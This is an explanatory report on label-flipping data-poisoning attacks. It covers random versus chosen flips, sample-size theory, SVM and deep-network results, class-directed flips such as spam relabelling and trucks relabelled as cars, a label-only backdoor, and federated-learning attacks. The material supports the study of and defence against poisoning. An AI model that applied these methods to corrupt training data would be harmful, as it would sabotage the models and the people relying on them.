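# Label-flipping attacks: random flips, the most damaging flips, and what an attacker must know about the learner

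## The attacker who can change only training labels

In a label-flipping attack, someone sabotages a machine learning model by replacing the correct labels of some training examples with wrong ones. The attacker changes neither the inputs nor the training code. The attack is a form of data poisoning, which includes every kind of tampering with training data. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, call label flipping the most straightforward form. Changing a label takes no technical skill, since anyone can write "cat" under a picture of a dog, but choosing which labels to change is harder. Someone able to change fifty labels out of ten thousand has to pick the fifty, and may know a great deal or next to nothing about the model that will train on them.

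### Training on labelled examples

Supervised learning starts from examples, each an input paired with a label. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the example of photographs labeled "cat" or "dog". For a malware detector, the inputs are program files, which the software converts into lists of numbers called features, and the labels are "malicious" and "benign". The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), describes training as adjusting the parameters to narrow the gap between the model's predictions and the labels in the training set. A loss function measures that gap. The simplest one is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The average of this loss over the training set is the training error, and its average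 over examples not used in training is the test error.

The owner of the model cares about test error on correctly labelled examples, but the algorithm uses only the training loss, where false labels count the same as true ones. Diochnos therefore uses "risk" when the examples are uncorrupted and "disagreement rate" when some of them may be corrupt. An algorithm can minimize the disagreement rate and still return a poor classifier.

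Researchers first studied label flips on the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier for two classes, conventionally written +1 and −1. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) writes the SVM as f(x) = w·x + b, where x is the list of features, w is a list of weights and b is an offset. The sign of f(x) gives the predicted class, and the inputs with f(x) = 0 form the boundary between the classes. If several boundaries separate the two classes of points, the SVM takes the one with the widest empty strip around it, running from f(x) = −1 to f(x) = +1. The distance from the boundary to the edge of the strip, called the margin, equals 1/‖w‖, so small weights mean a wide margin.

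Real data seldom separates cleanly, and the SVM therefore lets examples violate the margin at a price. The price is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)) for an example with label y. It is zero when the example lies on its own side, clear of the strip, and it grows in a straight line as the example strays. Training minimizes

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y f(x)),

where the sum runs over the training set. The regularization constant C sets the exchange rate between the two terms. With a large C the boundary shifts to accommodate individual examples; with a small C the margin stays wide and some examples end up on the wrong side. Take an example that sits well inside the positive class, at f(x) = 3. Under its true label it costs nothing. If an attacker flips the label to −1, the same example at the same spot costs 1 + 3 = 4, and on that term, at least, a different boundary would now score better.

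Only some of the training examples, called support vectors, determine the boundary. They lie on the edge of the strip, inside it, or on the wrong side. An example far out on its own side could be removed without moving the boundary. The training problem can also be written in a form where each example i has a weight αᵢ between 0 and C, and f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b. The kernel k measures how similar two inputs are, and a suitable choice of k gives the SVM curved boundaries. Examples with αᵢ = 0 drop out of the sum, and the rest are the support vectors. An attacker can therefore turn an example with no weight into a support vector by flipping its label, but C limits the weight of any single example, mislabelled or not.

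### Where outsiders can reach the labels

Labelling is slow, and organisations often hand it to strangers. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label the stance of posts. They admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 98% and a record of at least 1,000 tasks. Agreement between annotators in the first two batches of 1,000 posts was still only 0.746 and 0.710, against an expected 0.7975, because several prolific workers were labelling at random or by a fixed rule without reading. After the researchers removed those workers and had the posts labelled again, agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908. The workers presumably wanted quick pay, but an attacker who wanted to break the classifier could have held the same accounts. The check also depended on comparing labels from eight people for each post, which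 is impossible in a dataset with one label per item.

An attacker can also reach the labels through the supply chain. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of classifiers that recognise vehicles by their sound, considers a compromised annotation vendor or a malicious insider with write access to the annotation files.

Systems that learn from user feedback are even more exposed. Xiao and colleagues point to collaborative spam filters, where an attacker needs only an account that the filter protects, and to PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that could ask users to confirm its verdicts. Bursztein (2018), who led anti-abuse research at Google, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* that advanced spammer groups regularly marked large amounts of spam as "not spam" to skew Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018,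 but gives no figure for any harm they did.

Labels can also come from another machine. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) note that a shared teacher model, whose outputs serve as labels for training a second model, gives a third party control over the labels but not the data. Malware detectors commonly take their labels from antivirus engines. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) planted tiny malicious patterns in harmless Android apps, which the engines then flagged, and the false verdicts passed into the training data. Changing 0.015% of that data was enough to make a detector misclassify particular harmless apps that the attacker had not touched. How hard a label is to flip depends on how the engines' verdicts are combined. One labelling scheme in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) counts a file as benign only if all 13 engines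 agree, so a single false alarm mislabels a harmless program, but an attacker must fool all 13 to pass malware off as benign.

With language models, an attacker can also corrupt the ratings of preferred answers that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists this preference stage among the parts of training open to poisoning.

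### Honest mistakes and altered inputs

Training labels can be wrong without any attacker. Diochnos lists human error, ambiguous cases, faulty annotation pipelines and failing sensors as causes, and treats deliberate manipulation separately. A dog labeled "cat" looks the same in the dataset whether the label was a mistake or an attack, but an attacker may have chosen that example because mislabeling it would most damage the model's performance. Honest annotators don't choose their mistakes this way, though they do mislabel ambiguous items more often than clear ones. A random flip, which changes the label of an example picked by chance without regard to the input or the model, is therefore a simplification of honest error as well as the crudest kind of attack.

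*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes label flipping from attacks that alter inputs by setting separate limits on changes to features (ε) and changes to labels (ν). Its attacker may modify up to n training examples within those limits. Setting ε = 0 gives label flipping, while ν = 0 gives a clean-label attack, which changes the inputs and keeps the labels. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) forbids its attacker from changing features, adding or deleting examples, or interfering with the optimizer.

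The antivirus cases fall on both sides of this line. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists malware classification in its taxonomy of attacks as a typical clean-label setting, because attackers can submit files but outside engines label them. Yet Lan and colleagues obtained wrong labels by submitting files. Their attacker edited the inputs and so is not strictly a label flipper, but the detector's owner ends up with much the same problem.

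### Aim, budget and knowledge

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. For an attacker who can change only labels, capability is mostly the number of labels they can change.

An availability attack tries to raise the model's overall error until the model is useless. A targeted attack tries to cause particular mistakes while keeping overall accuracy high to avoid suspicion. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, for example, the attacker wants the model to classify trucks as cars and otherwise work normally. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever a trigger pattern appears in the input. Attackers usually create one by adding the trigger to some training images and relabeling them, but an attack called FLIP changes only the labels. Dey and Islam reproduced FLIP on CIFAR-10,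 a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With 3% of the training labels flipped, the model classified 99.7% of test images containing the trigger as the attacker's chosen class, and its ordinary accuracy fell by about three percentage points. The attacker still has to place the trigger in the images given to the finished model.

The flip budget is the largest number or share of labels the attacker may change. Without one the problem is trivial, since an attacker who flips every label in a two-class dataset teaches the opposite rule. Xiao and colleagues let the attacker change at most L labels, with L fixed in advance and every flip counting equally. Percentages from different studies aren't always comparable, because the denominators vary. Dey and Islam's 3% budget is 1,500 flips out of 50,000 examples, but in the truck-to-deer version of the attack, 1,297 of those flips were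 on truck images, about a quarter of all the trucks in the training set. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, the budget is a share of the labels that the attacker controls in each round of training, which may be a small part of the whole.

Demontis and colleagues list four things an attacker may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm with the objective it minimizes, and the trained parameters. A label flipper acts before those parameters exist, but a well-informed one can compute them ahead of time by running the victim's algorithm on the victim's data with a trial set of flips. For an SVM, this reproduces the victim's weights because the training problem has a single best w. A deep network starts training from random weights, so an attacker who doesn't know them gets only a similar model.

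Full knowledge here means that the attacker knows the training data, the features, the algorithm and its settings. Partial knowledge means that the attacker knows some of these and guesses or approximates the rest, often by training a surrogate model to stand in for the victim's. The literature prefers the terms "white-box" and "black-box", but sources define "black-box" differently, so it is safer to state what the attacker knows. The black-box attacker of Demontis and colleagues knows the features and can collect similar data. NIST reserves "black-box" for attackers with minimal or no knowledge, and lists those same two advantages as typical of a "gray-box" attack.

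### The most harmful label

According to Papernot and colleagues, the label-only attacker's task is to "find the most harmful label given partial or full knowledge" of the defender's learning algorithm. Their baseline is to change labels at random. In the SVM experiments they cite, randomly changing around 40% of the labels did serious damage.

With two classes, each example has only one wrong label, so the attacker chooses only which example to flip. With ten, the attacker must also choose among nine wrong labels. An attacker with a budget of many flips wants the most harmful set, which may not consist of the flips that do the most harm individually. Harm is also hard to measure. The searches that Papernot and colleagues reviewed require training a new model for every candidate flip to measure its effect. Papernot and colleagues attribute this computational burden to the poorly understood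 relation between accuracy on training data and accuracy on test data.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) repeated the framing almost word for word, with "most vulnerable" in place of "most harmful", the same random baseline and the same cited experiments. The two surveys therefore count as one piece of evidence for the claim. Chakraborty and colleagues also covered training-time attacks only briefly, reasoning that these need a more powerful adversary and so are uncommon. That is hard to reconcile with Bursztein's report, from the same year, of spammers who needed little more than a supply of email accounts.

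*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes random flips, which require only the training data, from chosen flips, which require access to the model and the training procedure. But an attacker can also choose flips without a model, for example by relabeling trucks as cars. The questions are then how much damage random flips do, how much more the same number of flips can do when the attacker chooses them, and how much the attacker must know about the data, the algorithm and the architecture to choose flips that do more damage than random ones.

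## Random label flips

An attacker who knows nothing about the model can flip labels at random. Researchers use the damage this causes as a baseline for attacks that choose labels more cleverly. But "random" covers several procedures, so the same percentage can mean quite different numbers of wrong labels.

### What a percentage of random flips means

In the simplest procedure, the attacker picks a fraction r of the training examples at random and gives each one a wrong label. With 10,000 examples and r = 20%, exactly 2,000 labels are wrong. Theorists usually flip each label independently with probability r instead, so the number of wrong labels varies, here by about 40 either way. Angluin and Laird (1988) introduced this version in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, and most of the mathematics below goes back to them.

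An attacker can also pick a share q of the examples and redraw their labels at random from all k classes, including the correct one. If the classes are equally likely, each redraw has a 1/k chance of giving the correct label, so a share of about q(k − 1)/k of all the labels ends up wrong. Redrawing 40% of the labels therefore makes about 20% of them wrong with two classes and about 36% with ten.

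Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning by who chooses the examples to corrupt. Under noise, chance determines which examples can be corrupted and there is no set budget, whereas a poisoner has a budget and chooses the examples. An attacker who flips labels at random has a budget but leaves the choice of examples to chance, so theorems about noise apply almost unchanged.

### Why the ideal boundary stays where it is

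In a two-class problem, let p be the probability that an input x has the label +1. Inputs can be ambiguous, so p may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best possible classifier predicts +1 wherever p exceeds one half, and its boundary lies where p equals one half.

Now flip every label with probability r. A positive label in the corrupted data is either a true positive that the attacker left alone, with probability p(1 − r), or a true negative that the attacker flipped, with probability (1 − p)r. The new probability of a positive label is therefore

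p′ = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = (1 − 2r)p + r.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½).

While r is below one half, the factor 1 − 2r is positive, so p′ stays on the same side of one half as p and the ideal boundary does not move. For an input with p = 0.9, flipping 20% of the labels lowers the probability to 0.74 and flipping 40% lowers it to 0.58, which is still a majority. When r is one half, every input has p′ = ½ and the labels carry no information. When r is above one half, the majority label is wrong everywhere, and a learner trained on these labels would learn the opposite rule.

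Something similar holds for classifiers that are not ideal. If a classifier has a certain true error, its expected disagreement rate with the flipped labels is

r + (1 − 2r) × (true error),

a formula that Diochnos takes from Angluin and Laird. Suppose one classifier errs on 5% of inputs and another on 10%. With 20% of labels flipped they disagree with the data 23% and 26% of the time, and with 40% flipped, 41% and 42%. The better classifier still comes out ahead. This holds even if no classifier under consideration is perfect.

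The ranking argument counts mistakes, however, and an SVM minimizes the hinge loss. Suppose an example costs a under its true label and b under the false one. After random flips its average cost is

(1 − r)a + rb = (1 − 2r)a + r(a + b).

If the loss counts mistakes, a + b always equals 1, because each prediction is wrong for exactly one of the two labels, so the last term is the same for every classifier. With the hinge loss, a + b equals 2 for an example inside the SVM's strip and 1 + |f(x)| for one outside it. Random flips therefore act as an extra penalty on confident predictions, right or wrong. At r = 20%, an example on the correct side of the boundary has an average loss of 0.8 at f(x) = 3, compared with 0.4 at the edge of the strip. With enough data, an SVM flexible enough to fit each region separately still predicts the majority label in each. A linear SVM may have to fit some regions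 worse to fit others better, and the extra penalty can change which regions it fits well, so the guarantee for the ideal boundary does not fully apply to it.

The flip rate must also stay below one half at every input, not just on average. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of input, a and b, both truly positive. Kind a makes up 10% of the data and b the other 90%. If 60% of the labels on a and 48% of those on b are flipped at random, the overall rate is 49.2%. The true rule then disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but a false rule that calls a negative disagrees with only 47.2%, so the learner selects the false rule however much data it gets. An attacker could get the same result by flipping 6% of all the labels, as long as every flip fell on a.

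The damage depends on whether the attacker can choose which examples to target. Diochnos also considers an adversary who is offered examples by chance and decides whether to flip each one. Picking the classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels requires no more data against this adversary than against plain random flips. But in another example from the chapter, an attacker with a fairly modest budget who can choose the targets makes the same method return a catastrophically bad classifier.

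### The cost in data

Random flips leave the better classifier ahead but shrink its lead. A gap of five percentage points in true error becomes a gap of three points in disagreement when r is 20%, and one point when r is 40%. The learner has to measure that gap on a finite sample, where the observed rates wander around their true values by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. To make out a gap one fifth as wide, it needs 25 times as many examples. In general the requirement grows as 1/(1 − 2r)²:

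| Share of labels flipped | Examples needed, relative to r = 0 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

Angluin and Laird's theorem makes this exact for a learner choosing among N candidate classifiers, one of which is correct. In the form that Diochnos proves, the learner needs

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2r)²)

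examples to end up with an error below ε, except with probability δ. The proof follows the argument about gaps. Any candidate with a true error of ε or more disagrees with the labels at least ε(1 − 2r) more often than the correct one does. It is enough to measure every candidate's disagreement rate to within half that distance. A standard inequality (Hoeffding's) gives the sample size that does this for one candidate, and the logarithm pays for doing it for all N at once.

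Angluin and Laird illustrate the setting with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from travellers whose luggage colleagues have searched. The official wants to be right at least 80% of the time, so ε = 0.2, and wants to be 98% sure of achieving this, so δ = 0.02. With 1,000 candidate rules, the formula gives about 1,600 travellers if the searches reach the wrong verdict 20% of the time and about 14,400 if they do so 40% of the time. At r = 0 it gives 576, which is more than clean data requires. If every label is right, the official can discard any rule that a single traveller contradicts, and about 55 travellers are enough. This method fails as soon as one label is wrong, because it can discard the correct rule. The multiples in the table therefore compare learners who already allow for errors, and leave out the extra examples needed when labels go from perfect to slightly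 unreliable.

Later work tightened the dependence on ε and kept the dependence on r. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extended the result to infinite families of classifiers, with a sample size of order d/(εΔ²), up to logarithmic factors. The VC dimension d measures how flexible the family is, and Δ = ½ − r is the distance of r from ½, where labels carry no information. *Noise in Classification* (2020) compares this with arbitrary label errors, under which a learner needs on the order of d/ε² examples to come within ε of the best achievable error. Ignoring constants, for ε = 1% that is a hundred times the d/ε that random errors require.

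No algorithm can avoid needing more examples as more labels are flipped. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) proves a lower bound for the simplest case, in which the learner must only decide which of two classifiers produced the labels. If the classifiers differ on 5% of inputs and 20% of labels are flipped, any procedure given 12 examples will pick the wrong one at least a quarter of the time when the labels come from the classifier it identifies less reliably. With 40% flipped, the same is true with 123 examples. This tenfold rise is close to the ninefold rise in the table.

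The learner does not need the flip rate r in advance. The correct classifier can be expected to disagree with a share r of the labels, and no other classifier can be expected to disagree with fewer, so the lowest disagreement rate in a large sample estimates r. Angluin and Laird turned this into a procedure that tries upper limits for r of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on until one is consistent with the data. The owner of a dataset could measure a random attack this way if some available classifier would be perfect on clean labels. Otherwise, the estimate mixes the attacker's flips with the classifier's own errors.

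### More than two classes

With k classes, let each flip replace the label with one of the other k − 1, all equally likely. If class j has probability pⱼ at some input, its share of the corrupted labels there is

(1 − r)pⱼ + r(1 − pⱼ)/(k − 1) = (1 − rk/(k − 1))pⱼ + r/(k − 1).

Every class gets the same multiplier and the same added constant, so the most probable class stays the most probable as long as the multiplier is positive, which means r < (k − 1)/k. This limit is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten, where the false labels are split among nine classes. If an attacker flips 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset, 60% of clear photographs of trucks keep the label "truck", and each false label appears on only 4.4% of them, compared with 40% if there were two classes.

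Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that certain neural networks attain this threshold. If a network's estimates of the class probabilities converge to the true ones as the data grow, its error approaches the best achievable at any flip rate below (k − 1)/k. They conclude that such networks need no special protection against this kind of noise. The guarantee is for a dataset that grows without limit, but an attacker usually faces one of fixed size.

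### The claim that 40% is enough

Two surveys give a figure of 40% of the labels for random flips against an SVM. Because this is below one half, the flips do not move the ideal boundary, so the damage must come from the limits of the data or of the SVM.

The later survey states the 40% figure more firmly. Papernot and colleagues wrote that random changes were enough "as long as the adversary randomly flips about 40% of the training labels", which reads as a condition that the attacker must meet. Chakraborty and colleagues later wrote that a random flip of 40% is "sufficient to degrade the performance" of SVMs. Neither survey gives the size of the drop. Both also describe the baseline as drawing new labels from a random distribution, but then quote a figure for flips. With two classes, a label redrawn uniformly at random changes only half the time, so the share of labels redrawn is about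 twice the share flipped.

Both surveys take the figure from *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), who call it a preliminary investigation. They were mainly interested in an adversary who controls some of the training data and tries to subvert the SVM, and in a corrected SVM that resists such tampering.

The damage from flipping 40% of the labels depends on the data. Suppose a linear SVM trains on 400 examples with 300 features each. A flat boundary in 300 dimensions can separate 400 points under almost any assignment of two labels, so the SVM can fit the false labels instead of following the true majority. By the squared law, the 400 labels are also worth only about as much as 16 clean ones, which is very little evidence for setting 300 weights. With two features and the same 400 examples, the SVM would have far more evidence per weight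 and far less room to fit each flip.

Papernot and colleagues also describe a heuristic that first flips the points the model classifies with confidence. According to the survey, it had to flip about 30% of the labels to cause drops comparable to those from random flipping. If these figures are accurate, the heuristic needed a quarter fewer flips than random flipping. Chakraborty and colleagues leave out the 30% figure.

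Papernot and colleagues thought it unclear whether random flipping would work as well with more than two classes, and the k-class formula is one reason to doubt it. At a 40% flip rate, the gap between the true class and the other classes shrinks to 20% of its original size with two classes, but only to 56% with ten.

### Three classifiers at 5 to 20%

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured random flips at lower rates on two ten-class datasets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). From each they took 8,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing. They picked 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images at random and gave each a randomly chosen wrong label. They then trained logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities), a linear SVM and a random forest (which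 takes a vote among 100 decision trees). The table gives the accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

| Dataset and model | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 87.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 79.1% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 78.0% |
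| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.4% |

With 20% of labels flipped, the linear models lost between five and seven points of accuracy, and the forest lost less than one. These are single runs with one random seed. On 2,000 test images, an accuracy near 80% varies by chance by about 0.9 points in either direction, so the forest's losses are too small to distinguish from zero, and the SVM's apparent recovery between 10% and 20% on Fashion-MNIST is probably chance. The difference between the forest and the linear models is too large to be explained that way.

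Khan and Abusaqer do not test why the forest held up, but voting is a likely reason. Each tree in a standard random forest trains on its own random resample of the data, so a false label affects only some of the trees, in different ways, and the other trees outvote them. Each linear model fits a single set of weights to all the training data, including every false label, and with 784 pixels as features, it can adjust those weights considerably to fit the false labels. Khan and Abusaqer warn against concluding that random forests resist poisoning in general. In the same study, a backdoor that added a small white square to some training images worked on the forest almost every time.

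### Networks that memorize the flips

Deep networks can fit false labels far more freely than a linear model can. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard image networks without changing any settings. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.8% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. When trained on the true labels, the same network reached about 86% on the test images. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Training took only slightly longer than on true labels.

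Zhang and colleagues found that weight decay, which penalizes large weights much as the SVM's first term does, stopped AlexNet from memorizing random labels but did not stop the small Inception network. They also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n inputs with d features each. For CIFAR-10, that is roughly 100,000 parameters, far fewer than the small Inception network's 1.6 million or so.

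They also tried intermediate rates, redrawing each label with probability p from all ten classes, so that p = 40% meant about 36% wrong labels. At every rate, the networks fitted all the training labels perfectly, including the false ones. Test error rose steadily with p and reached 90%, the level of guessing, only when every label was random. So a network can memorize every flip and still classify most new images correctly when the share of flips is moderate. But the damage starts well before the 90% threshold, because the guarantee below that threshold assumes a learner with enough data to average out the false labels, and a network that reproduces each one has not done this.

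*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) repeated the random-label experiment with data augmentation, the routine practice of training on cropped, mirrored or recoloured copies of each image. The networks still learned useful features in most of their layers and fitted the random labels only in the last few. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that had perfectly memorized the same random labels still gave substantially different answers on unseen images. If that carries over to partly flipped datasets, an attacker who flips labels at random can raise a network's error but has little control over which mistakes it makes.

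In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion. For each correctly labelled MNIST digit, they added 100 copies of digits with random labels, and a four-layer convolutional network still classified 91% of test images correctly. Only about 11 in every 101 training labels were right, while pure guessing would get 10.1 right on average. A perceptron, the simplest linear network, reached 40%. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels for each clean one, a 101-layer network reached 85%.

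The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they corrupted the data differently. Zhang and colleagues kept the dataset the same size, so each false label replaced a true one, as in a label-flipping attack. Rolnick and colleagues kept all the clean examples and added false ones, and they found that losing correct labels does more harm than gaining false ones. Their training settings also favoured robustness, because they tried four learning rates at each noise level and kept the best. High noise called for a low rate, and someone unaware of an attack would have no reason to lower it.

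Their measurements fit the squared law well. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. The total number of examples, including those with random labels, therefore rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. Adding α random labels for each clean one shrinks the lead of the correct class by a factor of 1 + α, so the law predicts a rise by a factor of (51/11)², or about 21. The match may be partly luck, because the law comes from a theorem about choosing among a fixed list of classifiers, which is not how a deep network learns.

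Rolnick and colleagues explained the effect of random labels by how a network trains. It trains on small batches of examples, and each batch pushes the weights in the direction that reduces its loss. The pushes from random labels point in scattered directions and roughly cancel, which leaves a weak but consistent push from the correct labels. The effect is like training on smaller batches, and larger batches partly make up for it.

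This cancelling depends on the false labels being scattered across the wrong classes. In another test, with 20 noisy labels for each clean digit, Rolnick and colleagues made the false labels favour particular wrong classes. Accuracy stayed close to that under uniform noise until the most common false label was nearly as frequent as the correct one, and then it fell. They assumed that the errors came from an unknown random process, not an adversary. An attacker who can tell the classes apart can concentrate the flips, changing labels only from one class to one other.

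## Flips aimed at one class, chosen without a model

An attacker who knows nothing about the learner may still know what the labels mean. Someone who wants spam delivered, for example, can relabel only spam messages, marking them as legitimate. Zhao and colleagues report that such flips work particularly well on spam filters, where flipping a small fraction of labels this way significantly degrades detection. This report calls a flip from one chosen class to another "class-directed".

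### Why flips in one direction move the boundary

Let p again be the probability that an input is truly positive. Suppose the attacker flips positive labels with probability ρ₊ and negative labels with probability ρ₋. The probability of a positive label then becomes

p′ = (1 − ρ₊)p + ρ₋(1 − p),

as *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows. A learner that follows the majority label predicts "positive" only where p′ exceeds one half. As long as ρ₊ + ρ₋ is below 1, this means

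p > (½ − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

With equal rates, as in random flipping, the right-hand side is one half and the boundary stays in place. If the attacker flips only positives, ρ₋ is zero and no flipped negatives make up for the lost positives. This is one-sided noise, and the condition becomes

p > 1 / (2(1 − ρ₊)).

Flipping 20% of the positive labels raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.625, and flipping 40% raises it to 0.83. At 50% the threshold reaches 1, and no input can exceed it.

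In a set of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, an attacker relabels 2,000 of the spam messages as legitimate, so that ρ₊ = 0.4. If 80% of the messages containing a certain phrase are spam, only 48% of them carry the label "spam" after the attack, and the filter delivers messages with that phrase. If the same 2,000 flips had fallen at random on all 10,000 emails, 68% would still carry the label and the filter would block them. A phrase that occurs only in spam is safer, because 60% of the messages containing it keep the label "spam" even under the one-sided attack. In theory, then, one-sided flips change the filter's decision on ambiguous inputs first, and do not change it on clear ones until the attacker has flipped half the class.

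With more than two classes, an attacker also gains by sending all the flips to the same wrong class. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) shows that, for clear inputs, the true label remains the most common until the share flipped reaches s/(s + 1), where s is the number of wrong classes that share the false labels. With ten classes, the limit drops from 90% for random flips to 50% when one wrong class gets them all. Flipping half of one class in a dataset of ten equal classes changes only 5% of all the labels, though accuracy then collapses only on that class.

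One-sided flips leave every remaining "spam" label correct, which helps the defender. According to *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), learning from such labels reduces to learning from positive and unlabelled examples. A defender who knew the direction of the attack could trust the "spam" labels and treat the "legitimate" ones as unknown.

### Trucks relabelled as cars

*Poisoned Acoustics* tested class-directed flips on about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at intersections in Melbourne. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. The attacker picked 48 truck recordings at random and relabelled them "car". A small network trained on the altered labels classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, averaged over three runs. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack. The study describes 48 flips as 0.5% of the labels, but they are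 about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set.

The study explains the steady accuracy with a simple bound. Let b be the share of the test data that belongs to the attacked class. Overall accuracy is

b × (accuracy on that class) + (1 − b) × (accuracy on the rest).

If the attack doesn't change accuracy on the other classes, only the first term changes. Accuracy on the class can fall by at most 100 percentage points, so overall accuracy can fall by at most b, or 2.7 points for trucks. According to the study, this limit holds for any architecture and any attack method. The arithmetic involves no model, but the limit applies only if accuracy on the other classes doesn't fall. Someone who watches only overall accuracy could easily mistake a drop of that size for ordinary variation between training runs. A model that always answered "car" would score 84.4%.

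The bound allows for a small drop, but the study found none. If the clean network had recognised most trucks, misclassifying nearly all of them after the flips should have caused a drop of about 2.6 points. According to the study, the clean network classified almost no trucks as cars. Either it already mistook most of them for something else, or gains in the other classes happened to offset the loss on trucks. The one-sided formula gives another reason for doubt. Flipping 26% of a class raises the threshold only to 0.68, so a network that could clearly tell trucks apart should still have recognised them.

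The number of flips also had almost no effect on the success rate, which was 95.7% with 48 flips, 94.9% with 96 and 95.7% with 192. The training set contains fewer than 192 trucks. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 39 trucks. According to the study, the small size of the class partly explains the high success rate. The bound doesn't depend on this experiment, but confirming that 48 flips are enough would require repeating it and reporting how many trucks the clean network classifies correctly.

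### Participants who relabel their own data

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. A server sends out the current model, each participant trains it further on its own examples, and the server averages the results and starts another round. The server can't inspect the participants' labels, so a malicious participant can flip its own freely.

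Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, did the early work on class-directed flips in this setting. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 50 participants, and the server selected five of them in each of 200 rounds. Malicious participants relabelled all their images of one class as another, for example from dog to cat, so when 10% of participants were malicious, they flipped about 10% of the dog labels, or 1% of all labels. At that level, accuracy on the attacked class fell by about six points for each of the three pairs of classes tested, while accuracy on the eight classes outside the pair changed by at most 0.34 points in total. With 40% malicious participants, the model classified no dogs correctly, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. This drop is well inside the ten-point bound, probably because a model that never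 predicts "dog" classifies more cats correctly.

The attack did the most damage in the last rounds. The model recovered when the malicious participants stopped after round 75. Final accuracy on the attacked class was about 12 points lower on CIFAR-10, and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST, when at least one malicious participant took part in the final round than when none did.

*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) found much more resistance to this kind of attack in a pretrained network. The network already recognised sketches well, and ten participants trained only its final layer. The malicious participants relabelled all their circles as donuts.

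| Malicious participants | Circles relabelled | Test circles classed as donuts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.7% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% |

Three malicious participants did some damage where five did none, because the three happened to hold most of the circles. The damage depended on the share of the class relabelled, not the number of attackers. This fits the one-sided formula, under which clear inputs are classified correctly until half their labels are false. The 12.6% figure was still rising when training stopped after 50 rounds. The last row is also consistent with the bound, since circles were 10% of the test images and misclassifying nearly all of them lowered accuracy by 9.7 points.

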